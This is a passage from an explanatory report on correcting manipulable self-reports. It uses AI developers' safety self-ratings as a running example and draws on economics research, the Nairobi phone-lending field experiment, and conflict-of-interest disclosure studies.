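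An evaluator can easily check for stability by refitting and seeing whether the correction changes, but checking for optimality requires knowing how developers would behave under every other correction. Kehrenberg and colleagues give this as a reason why many methods aim for stability instead. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal corrections are close when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, so aiming for stability is reasonable if reporters hardly respond. It is least reliable when reporters respond strongly, which is also when the evaluator most needs to get the correction right.

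The optimum can lie on either side of the stable point. *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose that without a forecast, one group has a 70 percent chance of some event and another has a 30 percent chance, and that each point a forecast is above or below 50 moves the true chance a fifth of a point in the same direction. Forecasts of 75 and 25 percent are then stable and exactly right. Forecasts of about 83 and 17 percent are overconfident by nearly 7 points, but their average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because they push the outcomes closer to certainty. In this case, relying on the information more than the data justify reduces the error. But when the information comes from reports that people can inflate, relying on it more usually makes it worse.

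### How much weight to give the reports

So far the evaluator has changed only a constant. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the weight as well. Each reporter has a true score η (the "natural action", which is what it would report if nothing depended on it) and a gaming ability γ, which covers skill, resources and willingness to cheat. The evaluator scores a report x by the rule

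Y = βx + β₀

and the reporter responds with

x = η + mβγ.

The number m measures how easy or rewarding gaming is in general. Gaming grows with the weight β, because each point added to the report raises the score more when β is larger. The constant β₀ has no effect on gaming, so the evaluator can subtract the average inflation but not the differences in γ between reporters, as in Fischer and Verrecchia's model.

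Frankel and Kartik measure the loss by the average of (Y − η)² and split it in two. Let η̂ be the best straight-line estimate of the true score from the reports that people make under the rule. Then

average of (Y − η)² = average of (η̂ − η)² + average of (Y − η̂)².

The first term on the right is lost information, the error that remains even if the evaluator makes the best use of the reports. The second is misallocation, the extra error from using a rule that doesn't fit the reports.

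Their worked case sets m = 1 and assumes that true scores and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best constant, the total loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term arises because a weight β below 1 understates real differences between reporters. The second arises because gaming enters the report in proportion to β, and the rule multiplies it by β again before the loss is squared.

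| Weight β | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the reports) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (optimum) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (stable point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (take reports at face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Trusting the reports fully, with a weight of 1, is as bad as ignoring them. An evaluator would choose that weight from records made before anyone had a reason to game, when reports equalled true scores. Refitting improves on it greatly and settles at a weight of 0.68. The best rule uses an even lower weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive stable weight, whatever the correlation between true scores and gaming.

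Lowering the weight slightly from the stable point helps because lost information falls steadily as the weight falls, while misallocation barely rises. Misallocation is zero at the stable point, its minimum, so a small change in the weight adds almost nothing to it. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.66 reduces lost information by about 0.014 and adds only 0.002 of misallocation. The evaluator should keep lowering the weight until a further reduction would add as much misallocation as it removes in lost information, which happens at 0.59.

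The same calculation applies to the developers whose inflation averaged 6 points with a standard deviation of 5. The evaluator gave their reports a weight of 0.8, which was a stable point. Lowering the weight to the optimum, about 0.71, reduces average inflation only from 6 points to 5.4 and the typical error only from 4.5 points to 4.3. When gaming is unrelated to true scores, the best weight is never less than about 79 percent of the stable one, so an evaluator who has refitted properly already has most of the available accuracy.

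Commitment can help far more when reporters with low true scores are the most eager to game. Frankel and Kartik think this pattern is plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In an extreme version of the model, the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the reports, while the best rule is almost perfect. An evaluator who suspects that the least safe developers inflate their scores the most therefore has more reason to consider alternatives to refitting.

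### When a lower weight is the wrong answer

The argument for a lower weight depends on reporters differing in their ability to game and on the gaming having no use. If all reporters had the same γ, they would all add the same amount, and on a scale without a maximum the evaluator could subtract that amount and keep full weight. On a scale with a maximum, reports can bunch at the top, as safety scores near 100 would. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that a lower weight can then help even if all reporters have the same gaming ability.

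Gaming ability may also be worth measuring. A student good at preparing for tests may do well in later courses, and a developer good at assembling safety documentation may be good at running a safety programme. If the evaluator wants to estimate a mixture of η and γ, the best weight is higher than the stable one when γ's share of the mixture is above a threshold, which is about 38 percent with m = 1 and no correlation. An evaluator who wants to encourage the effort itself may also prefer a higher weight, whereas one who counts the effort spent on gaming as a loss should choose an even lower one.

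Credit scoring provides a different kind of exception. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) studies borrowers who can either raise a reported figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. Only the borrower knows what raising it would cost them. If the figure predicts repayment only weakly, the lender should reduce its weight so that few borrowers manipulate it. If it predicts repayment strongly, the lender may do best by increasing the weight until every borrower manipulates it. Every figure is then inflated by the same amount, so the lender can correct for this by lowering the constant in its formula, and its predictions are as good as if manipulation were impossible.

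Suppose a safety form has one answer that developers can doctor to gain 10 points. If half of them do it, subtracting 5 leaves every score wrong by 5. If all of them do it, subtracting 10 leaves no error. More doctoring leads to more accurate scores here because developers can only doctor the answer fully or not at all. When borrowers can manipulate by any amount and the cost rises with the square of that amount, Gamba and Hennessy find that the committed rule is numerically close to the stable one. An evaluator who encouraged every developer to doctor an answer would also teach the honest ones to cheat, a harm that prediction error doesn't measure.

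### Fitting the rule to the behaviour it will cause

Refitting discovers people's responses by provoking them. If the evaluator knows the costs of manipulation, it can calculate the responses beforehand. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure for this, starting from clean data that people produced before the rule existed:

1. Pick a candidate rule.
2. Change the clean data to what those people would have reported under that rule, given their costs.
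3. Measure how well the rule predicts the true outcomes from the altered data.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the best.

For developers with b = 9 and k = 0.5, the evaluator tries different values of the correction c until the inflation, (9 + c)/1.5, equals c. This gives a correction of 18, which the evaluator finds before announcing anything.

The part of the rule that has to change depends on what determines the cost of altering an input. In the case described earlier, the cost depends on the absolute size of the alteration, so everyone alters an input by the same amount and the statistician can correct for it by changing the constant. In company accounts, a cost that depends on the percentage change may be more realistic, since adding a million dollars to revenue is easier to hide in a large company than in a small one. People then inflate in proportion to their true figures,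 and the statistician has to lower the weight. Suppose the clean data give an input a weight of 1, and the cost parameter in Hennessy and Goodhart's quadratic formula is 2. The right weight to publish is about 0.73. Everyone then inflates the input by about 37 percent, and 0.73 times 1.37 is about 1, so the predictions are the same as they would have been with honest data.

This weight is lower than the clean one for a different reason than in Frankel and Kartik's model. Here everyone has the same disincentive to inflate, so the inflation is perfectly predictable and the lower weight reverses it without losing any information. Refitting the rule on the inflated data would give 0.73 again, so the statistician has no reason to change it. In their model, reporters differ in ways nobody can observe, so no rule can reverse the gaming completely.

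The procedure needs good estimates of the costs, but the usual checks on a statistical model do not reveal mistakes in them. According to an earlier abstract of Hennessy and Goodhart's paper, standard cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting, fails to detect this kind of bias. The held-back data come from the same period as the data used for fitting, when nobody was manipulating anything. A field experiment in Kenya tested a related method on people with real money at stake.

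Even with a perfect correction, people in the model pay for manipulation that gains them nothing, as Jiang's managers did. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores those costs and so gives the inputs more weight than is best for society. Averaging two different models reduces the waste, because manipulation costs rise with the square of each weight. If the two models have equal manipulation costs and use entirely different inputs, averaging them halves those costs.

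### Weighting several pieces of evidence

Most evaluators have more than one source of evidence, and some are harder to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a lender should give relatively more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history than to how much credit the borrower is using, if the history is harder to manipulate. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) works out the best weights for an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that sees several features of a person and publishes a single score for someone else to use in making a decision. The best score underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to keep the score right on average.

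A small extension of Frankel and Kartik's worked case shows the effect. It supplements the self-rating with a safety test that developers cannot game and whose random error is as large as the spread of true scores. In the first row below, the evaluator sees both results and uses the weights that fit best. In the middle row, a separate agency combines the results and the evaluator sees only the total. In the last row, the evaluator can commit to any weights.

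| Arrangement | Weight on self-rating | Weight on test | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sees both results | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Evaluator sees only a combined score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Evaluator commits to fixed weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The agency can't just copy the weights of 0.50 and 0.25. The evaluator would notice that the combined score understated the differences between systems and would scale it up by about 9 percent, which would give developers a stronger reason to inflate. The agency therefore puts extra weight on the test to correct the understatement, so the evaluator can use the resulting score without scaling it.

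In this example the evaluator makes better decisions with less information. If it saw the self-rating and the test separately, it would raise the weight on the self-rating, developers would expect this, and everyone would end up in the first row. Ball likewise explains the general result by noting that the decision maker prefers the score to full disclosure because the score eases their own commitment problem.

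### Keeping a rule that no longer fits best

An evaluator without such an agency must itself resist the temptation to change the weight once the reports are in. In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, developers who expect a weight of 0.59 game fairly little, so their reports are unusually informative. Any analyst who compares those reports with the audits will find that 0.74 fits better, and switching to it at that point would reduce the loss from 0.289 to 0.258.

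The evaluator saves 0.031, but only for one round. Developers who expect a weight of 0.74 will game more, so the next refit will give a weight of about 0.65. With further refits, the weight will move back and forth until it settles at 0.68, with a loss of 0.318. The evaluator loses 0.029 in every round after the first. A regulator that expects to score developers for many years should clearly keep its current weight. An official who will leave after this year's results, or who faces one especially important decision, has a reason to switch.

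Committing to a fixed correction is just as awkward. With half the developers honest, the best correction was 1.8 points, but reports under that correction were 3.6 points too high on average. Each year's audit would show the evaluator removing only half of the measured bias, and critics could correctly say that it was letting developers keep inflated scores. The evaluator would have to defend itself by predicting how developers would behave under a correction it had never tried, and it needs an estimate of the offset share to make that prediction credible.

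Commitment is also difficult when several organisations use the same reports. A single college that underweights test scores admits a worse class than its rivals and barely changes how much students prepare for the test. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the stable point as the likely result of competition, and suggest that more competition between colleges could make admissions less accurate. Insurers, customers and regulators who read the same safety self-ratings would be in a similar position. Each would gain by using the best-fitting weight, so they would keep using the lower weight only if they agreed on it or if someone with authority over all of them imposed it.

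## Disclosing, hiding or randomising the correction

An evaluator might hope to avoid gaming by not telling developers how it corrects their scores. Its four broad choices are to publish the rule ("we subtract 6 points from every self-rating"), publish only the rule's aim ("we adjust self-ratings for optimism"), adjust the scores without telling anyone, or publish several possible rules and draw one at random once the reports are in.

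| Choice | Gaming | Fairness | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rule | Reporters can aim at it exactly | Everyone knows the same thing | Anyone can recalculate the scores |
| Publish only the aim | Reporters have to guess, often wrongly | Favours reporters with experience or contacts | Outsiders can question the aim but not the rule |
| Keep it secret | Little extra gaming until reporters find out | Favours whoever finds out first | Only insiders can check |
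| Draw it at random | Less, under conditions set out below | Equal systems can get different results | Outsiders can check the odds and the draw |

In the model of developers with b = 9 and k = 0.5, inflation depends on the correction developers expect. Developers who expect none inflate by 6 points, so secretly subtracting 6 leaves no error. If they find out about the subtraction, they add back 4 of the 6 points.

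The problem is worse if developers know that a correction exists but have to guess its size. Those who guess 6 points inflate their scores by 10, and those who guess 12 inflate them by 14, so the evaluator has to know the guess to choose the right correction. If the evaluator applied the 18-point correction meant for developers who know its size, but did not disclose it, developers who guessed 6 would end up with scores 8 points too low.

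Randomising the constant doesn't help either. If the evaluator chooses between 12 and 24 by coin toss, these developers inflate by the average, 18, just as they would under a fixed correction of 18. Every corrected score is then 6 points too high or too low. Hiding or randomising can help more when the rule has weights or a pass mark.

### The Kenya experiment

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Nairobi that measured the downside of disclosure. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app similar to those of digital lenders, which use applicants' phone behaviour to decide on small loans. The app recorded calls, texts, battery levels and over a thousand other indicators. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to its prediction of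 a characteristic such as their income.

The first stage measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their ordinary habits. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some rates were negative. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could attribute average differences in behaviour to the payments.

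Texts were far easier to change than calls. The researchers estimated that a typical participant would send about 29 more texts a week if offered one cent per text, but make about two more calls if offered one cent per outgoing call. The payments barely changed average call length. People also differed in their ability to game the app, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

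The researchers then fitted two kinds of rule to predict y, the payment a person should receive given their true characteristic. The standard rule, which they fitted with a common method called LASSO, assumes that people will go on behaving as they did in the control weeks. For one behaviour with ordinary level x, it chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise

average of (y − α − βx)².

The strategy-robust rule replaces x with the behaviour that the rule itself would cause. If changing a behaviour by d units costs Cd²/2, a person who earns β per unit will change it by β/C. Someone with gaming ability γ, where 1 is typical, will change it by γβ/C. The robust rule therefore minimises

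average of (y − α − β(x + γβ/C))².

The first stage supplied x and C. The researchers could not observe γ fully, so they averaged over values drawn from its estimated distribution. A penalty limited both rules to three behaviours, which kept them short enough to read on a small screen. The method resembles Hennessy and Goodhart's procedure, but it uses measured costs instead of assumed ones and allows for hidden differences in people's ability to game the rules.

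The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each outgoing call and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It paid nothing for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, which people found harder to manipulate.

In the test phase, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned the target, the type of rule and the amount of disclosure. Some participants saw only the target and the reward, while others also saw the formula, with sliders for calculating their reward. The experiment compared publishing a rule with publishing only its aim, and every participant knew that a rule existed.

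The newest figures are in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). The errors below are typical gaps in dollars between what a rule paid and what it should have paid, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns exclude anyone the app had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in the rule.

| Rule | Aim only | Rule disclosed | Aim only, no earlier payment | Rule disclosed, no earlier payment |
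|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 (0.09) | 4.64 (0.16) | 5.12 (0.45) | 4.68 (0.16) |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 (0.06) | 4.13 (0.10) | 4.41 (0.27) | 4.11 (0.11) |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing a robust rule instead produced an error 9.3 percent higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule's error was about 11 percent higher when disclosed than when undisclosed. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that switching to robust rules removed 59 percent of the increase in error caused by disclosure (standard error 18.7 points).

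The evidence that the robust rule does better under disclosure is stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases error. Among people who had not previously been paid for the relevant behaviours, the disclosed robust rule still had an error 12 percent lower than the disclosed standard rule. But the standard rule's error was higher when the app hid the rule than when it disclosed it, so the 23 percent loss from disclosure doesn't appear in this group. The estimate for the hidden rule is imprecise, and the difference between hiding and disclosing is smaller than its standard error, so this doesn't show that disclosure helps. It does make the 23 percent figure less certain than its standard error suggests.

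The predictions were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and intelligence. The researchers preferred targets for which the two rules differed noticeably, so the advantage of robust rules may be smaller elsewhere.

Participants who saw only the aim were poor at guessing the rule. Across all the targets, 39 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75 percent when participants saw the formula. For example, someone trying to look like a high earner might send more texts, even though the rule deducted money for texts.

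The researchers' model of manipulation was useful despite some large errors. It predicted that disclosing a robust rule would raise the rule's error by 9.8 percent, close to the actual 9.3 percent. For disclosed standard rules, it predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are especially easy to game, which doesn't require knowing exactly how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. They also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. In simulations, a robust income rule based on those guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved by measuring how hard the behaviours were to manipulate, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none. A corrector who can't run an experiment could try such a survey, though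 two targets are too few to judge how often it would work.

### How a hidden rule can hurt the evaluator

Kenyan participants had little chance to learn the hidden rules, but AI developers can learn more by watching which systems pass. Such partial knowledge can be worse for the evaluator than full knowledge.

The developers in the earlier example care only about reaching a corrected score of 70 and will inflate by up to 10 points to get there. If the evaluator publishes that it subtracts 10 points, making the raw pass mark 80, every system gets the right result. If it hides the rule and developers conclude that a raw score of 79 is enough, those whose systems have uninflated scores from 70 to 79 report 79 and fail. Those with systems between 79 and 80 see no need to inflate, so they fail too. The developers' one-point mistake therefore fails every safe system with an uninflated score below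 80.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting increase in error the price of opacity. It is the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Even a good estimate can add many errors, because people who game a rule move only just past where they think the threshold is, so a small mistake about its position can change the result for many of them.

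Hiding the rule certainly causes more errors than publishing it if hiding changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong, because hiding can correct only the published rule's mistakes and most of the changed results must then be new mistakes. But hiding the rule can also reduce errors. If the evaluator set the raw pass mark too low, at 78, and developers knew it, systems with true scores of 68 and 69 would wrongly pass. If the mark were hidden and developers believed it was 80, they would not bother to inflate those systems' scores, and the evaluator would make no errors.

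By the same measure, hiding the robust rule in Kenya lowered the error by 42 cents. This doesn't contradict Ghalme and colleagues, who study people with enough examples to estimate the rule fairly accurately. Hiding a rule seems to help most when reporters know almost nothing about it, and to do the most harm when they have nearly worked it out.

An evaluator who knew that developers believed the mark was 79 could set it at 79. Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual methods for designing robust rules still work when the corrector can anticipate people's estimates. But hiding the rule makes it harder for the evaluator to know what developers believe.

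When a correction is hidden, some reporters can estimate it better than others. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the rule disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A new AI developer with no former evaluators on its staff might be at a similar disadvantage.

### Paying for one of two tasks at random

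*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies an employer who wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only the worker knows which. If the employer pays a known rate for each task, the worker concentrates too heavily on the easier one. Even if the employer lets the worker choose among several such contracts, no set of contracts gets both types of worker to put some effort into both tasks.

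The employer may do better by committing to choose at random between two pay schedules, each favouring a different task. Suppose a developer has ten days to work on misuse safeguards or reliability, and each day earns one point in either area. It will spend all ten days on whichever is easier. Now suppose a coin toss after the work decides which area earns two points a day and which earns nothing. A developer that dislikes risk will divide its time, because five days on each area earn 10 points for certain, while ten days on one earn either 20 points or none.

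Ederer and colleagues identify three situations in which some published contract does better than any random one:

- The worker has no private information about which task is easier.
- The worker does not mind risk enough for the random contract to produce effort on both tasks.
- The employer does not value balanced effort enough.

A random contract exposes the worker to more risk, so the employer has to pay more. The employer still gains overall if the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other. It also gains if the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures performance precisely, or if the measurement errors are small or affect both tasks alike. The proofs cover extreme versions of these cases, in which the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the worker found easier. The results are similar when the employer picks the pay schedule after the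 work is done, because the worker is still uncertain while working.

The worker's dislike of risk is essential. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people in their model care only about their average payment, so uncertainty about the weights would not change their average behaviour. A start-up whose only product depends on one safety score probably dislikes risk a great deal, but a large company that submits dozens of systems may not, since its good and bad draws will roughly balance out.

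### Passing and failing at random

Randomness can also discourage gaming among people who don't mind risk, by making each improvement in a score worth less. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified and the others can disguise themselves as qualified. Disguise takes effort, so they use it only if it raises their chance of passing by more than 50 percentage points. Any fixed rule is right only half the time, because if it passes everyone who looks qualified, everyone will look qualified. A published rule that passes everyone who looks qualified and a random half of the rest is right 75 percent of the time. Nobody uses a disguise under this rule, because it would raise their chance of passing by only 50 points, from 50 to 100 percent.

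Fixed rules do badly in this example because the evaluator cannot set a higher standard than "looks qualified". It can set one on a longer scale, as when it required a raw score of 80. That rule made no mistakes, but developers of safe systems had to inflate their reports to pass. With the same developers, the evaluator could instead raise the chance of passing by 10 percentage points for each reported point, from 0% at 65 to 100% at 75. Developers would then lose at least as much as they gained by inflating a report by a point, so all of them would report truthfully. However, an unsafe system with a score of 68 would pass 30% of the time, and a safe one with a score of 72 would fail equally often.

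Suppose there is one system at each point of the scale. Under the fixed mark, the developers of safe systems lose about as much as five passes are worth, all of it spent on inflation. Under the random rule, they lose nothing, but the rule makes about 2.5 wrong decisions on average. The random rule is better if a wrong decision is as bad as one developer losing a pass.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this result. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus the effort qualified people put into manipulation, and show that a rule that gives nobody a reason to manipulate can always achieve the highest possible value. This requires that people have a single score, that lowering it takes no effort, and that changing it in one step takes no more effort than changing it in several. The result can fail if manipulation effort is given less weight than accuracy. A safety evaluator would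 probably worry much more about passing an unsafe system than about a developer's wasted effort, so might reasonably prefer the fixed mark.

Random rules also work only if the evaluator commits to following them. Once every developer has reported truthfully, the evaluator can see which systems are above 70 and could make perfect decisions by ignoring the draw. Braverman and Garg prove that an evaluator is similarly tempted whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. If developers expect the evaluator to ignore the draw, they will start inflating again. A public draw that outsiders can verify would be harder to ignore.

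The law may require identical applicants to receive identical results, which would rule out randomising the correction. Evaluators who each randomise separately would also have to coordinate, because a developer that fails with one could try another.

Braverman and Garg suggest instead making the evidence noisier, for example by limiting what the decision maker sees. An institution can more easily commit to not collecting information than to ignoring it afterwards. Their examples include a majority and a minority who are equally qualified but face different manipulation costs. A single fixed rule is less accurate for the minority whether its costs are higher or lower. Adding the right amount of noise makes the rule equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases more accurate overall. These are constructed examples, and the right amount of noise depends on the costs, so an evaluator couldn't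 assume that adding noise would always help.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a scoring formula can invite gaming. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut full-time enrolment to raise their students' median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010, *U.S. News* indicated that it would no longer fully disclose important details of its method.

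Hiding a correction works only while it stays secret, and a flat correction is unusually easy to discover. A developer that submits a rating of 80 and receives a corrected score of 74 can subtract to find that the correction is 6 points. If the evaluator announces only passes and failures but allows resubmissions, the developer can halve the range of possible marks with each submission. Five submissions narrow a 20-point range to less than one point.

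Outsiders have worked out more complicated rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study an African digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Ghalme and colleagues mention a public campaign in Germany that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

An evaluator that keeps its correction secret will also be unprepared when developers learn of it. Its records show how developers behave when they don't know the rule, so it can't use those records to estimate the offset share. A published correction may work less well in its first year, but the evaluator can observe how developers respond and adjust the correction.

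Secret rules are also hard to audit. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator made an arithmetic mistake, favoured one developer, changed the correction to make its own record look better or broke a promise to leave the rule alone. Where the rules affect individuals, secrecy may also conflict with the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

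Hiding the rule also disadvantages honest reporters. A developer that wants to improve its safeguards can't tell which evidence the evaluator values and may work on the wrong things, much as Kenyan participants who saw only the rule's aim often changed the wrong behaviour. If a rule rewards only things worth doing, some of the response to disclosing it is real improvement. The response in Kenya was not real improvement, because making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income.

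### Publishing the method but not the test

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by publishing the method, including the weights and the correction, while keeping the test items secret. Students taking school examinations, for example, know the syllabus and the marking scheme but not the questions, so the safest way to prepare is to study everything. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who recommended it for civil service examinations in 1830. They also quote Bevan and Hood, who used the comparison with examinations in 2004 to argue for less predictable assessment of English hospitals.

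Under this arrangement, outsiders can check how the evaluator calculated a score, and developers know what the evaluator wants but can't prepare answers to particular questions. The evaluator could show the current questions to an independent auditor in confidence, then publish them after their last use. A self-rating form has no hidden questions, but the evaluator could keep secret which answers it will check against evidence, so developers would have a reason to make every answer accurate.

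The support for this approach is mostly an imperfect analogy with exams. It assumes that the evaluator wants candidates to cover the whole syllabus, and that they can't do well just by practising the usual format. Keeping items secret also offers less protection against a model that has learned from published text what such tests usually look like.

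## How advisers, project planners and health insurers responded to known corrections

People outside AI have worked under known corrections for years, so we can compare the models' predictions with what happened. Advisers in laboratory experiments have written advice for people who would also read a warning about that advice. British planners add standard percentages to the estimated cost of public projects. The US government cuts the health scores of people in private Medicare plans before it pays their insurers. Only the experiments compare people who faced a correction with similar people who didn't, so they are the best evidence of what the corrections caused.

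### Advice that comes with a warning

Disclosing a conflict of interest works like an informal correction. A listener who learns that an adviser earns more from high estimates should discount the advice, and the adviser can anticipate this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse, because listeners discount too little and advisers exaggerate more. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiments in detail.

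In the first experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the value of six jars of coins or advised others who did. The jars held between about $10 and $27. Estimators saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator.

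Estimators earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing for errors beyond $5. One group of advisers was on the same pay scale. The other advisers earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, from $1 for an excess of 50 cents to $5.50 for any excess over $5. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator how the adviser earned money. All advisers also wrote down a private best guess and earned up to $2 if it was accurate, so the researchers could compare their advice with their beliefs.

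| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

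Disclosure more than doubled conflicted advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private guesses to $7.10. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice rose by $4, and their errors grew significantly. Their pay also fell, but the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average estimate under disclosure was $18.14. The averages were this close by accident. Most people undervalued the jars, so exaggerated advice raised the average estimate towards the true value, while individual estimates became more scattered. Anyone checking only the average bias would therefore have judged disclosure a success.

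In a second experiment, published in 2011, the same researchers avoided that problem by using house prices. The 261 participants either estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university or advised an estimator. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and the basic facts, and advisers also saw tax valuations and recent sale prices of comparable houses. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four houses, so a reputation for honesty had some value. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned up to $5.50 when the estimate was at least $50,000 too high.

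Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000 a house on average, whether or not they disclosed this. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, although their private guesses were close to everyone else's. Estimators discounted disclosed advice significantly more than undisclosed advice. Their average estimate was still about $8,000 higher with disclosure, though that difference could be due to chance. Their pay fell from $1.37 to 87 cents a house, a statistically significant drop.

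These results give rough estimates of the offset share. For every extra dollar that estimators took off, advisers added about $1.60 in the jar experiment and $1.30 in the house experiment. Both figures are imprecise, and the advisers could only guess at the discount. Still, the offset share cannot exceed 100 percent in the model of a developer with a target, so something besides compensation for the discount probably affected the advice.

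### Compensation and permission

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two ways in which disclosure can increase exaggeration. In *strategic exaggeration*, the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, exaggerating feels less wrong to the adviser because a listener who has read a warning seems partly responsible for believing the advice.

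In the earlier model, strategic exaggeration is a response to the correction c, while moral licensing lowers k, the cost of misreporting. For the developer with b = 9 and k = 0.5, a 6-point correction raised inflation from 6 points to 10. If the announcement also lowers k to 0.2, inflation reaches 12.5 points. The developer has then added 6.5 points in response to a 6-point correction, an apparent offset share of 108 percent.

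An evaluator can weaken strategic exaggeration by making a smaller correction, but even a trivial correction might make developers feel permitted to exaggerate if the evaluator implies that everyone does. Announcing "we subtract 6 points because developers exaggerate" could encourage that feeling more than announcing the same subtraction with a reminder that each raw answer must be true. None of these experiments compared such wordings.

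Loewenstein and colleagues admit that strategic exaggeration is odd behaviour for a purely selfish adviser. If more biased advice would earn more, such an adviser should have given it before the disclosure. The theory makes sense only if something, such as discomfort about lying, was holding the adviser back.

Follow-up studies found some support for both explanations. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. In a separate study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. This is good evidence that disclosure changes moral judgments, but it doesn't show how much of the exaggeration in the jar experiment came from licensing and how much from strategy.

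### When a warning helps

Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Church and Kuang which suggests that disclosure does more good when listeners can punish biased advisers. They also cite 2009 work by Koch and Schmidt on experience and reputation, which suggests that listeners may learn how to react to disclosures after many rounds of feedback. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that punishment or repeated feedback would be practical in most real situations, where bias is hard to identify and people have few chances to learn.

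A patient choosing a treatment has these problems, but an evaluator that audits many systems and deals with the same developers every year has fewer. Cain also expects disclosure to help experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount the advice. But reputation and feedback need time to work. The house experiment had fixed pairs and announced true prices in its later rounds, but disclosure still hurt the estimators.

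In another of the 2011 studies, people who had advice only from someone with a conflict of interest took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted adviser's advice was clearly biased and they received both opinions together.

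An evaluator that subtracts by formula wouldn't make some of the listeners' mistakes, such as drifting towards a number they have just seen. In a study by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Warnings that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down had no detectable effect on how far their estimates moved towards it.

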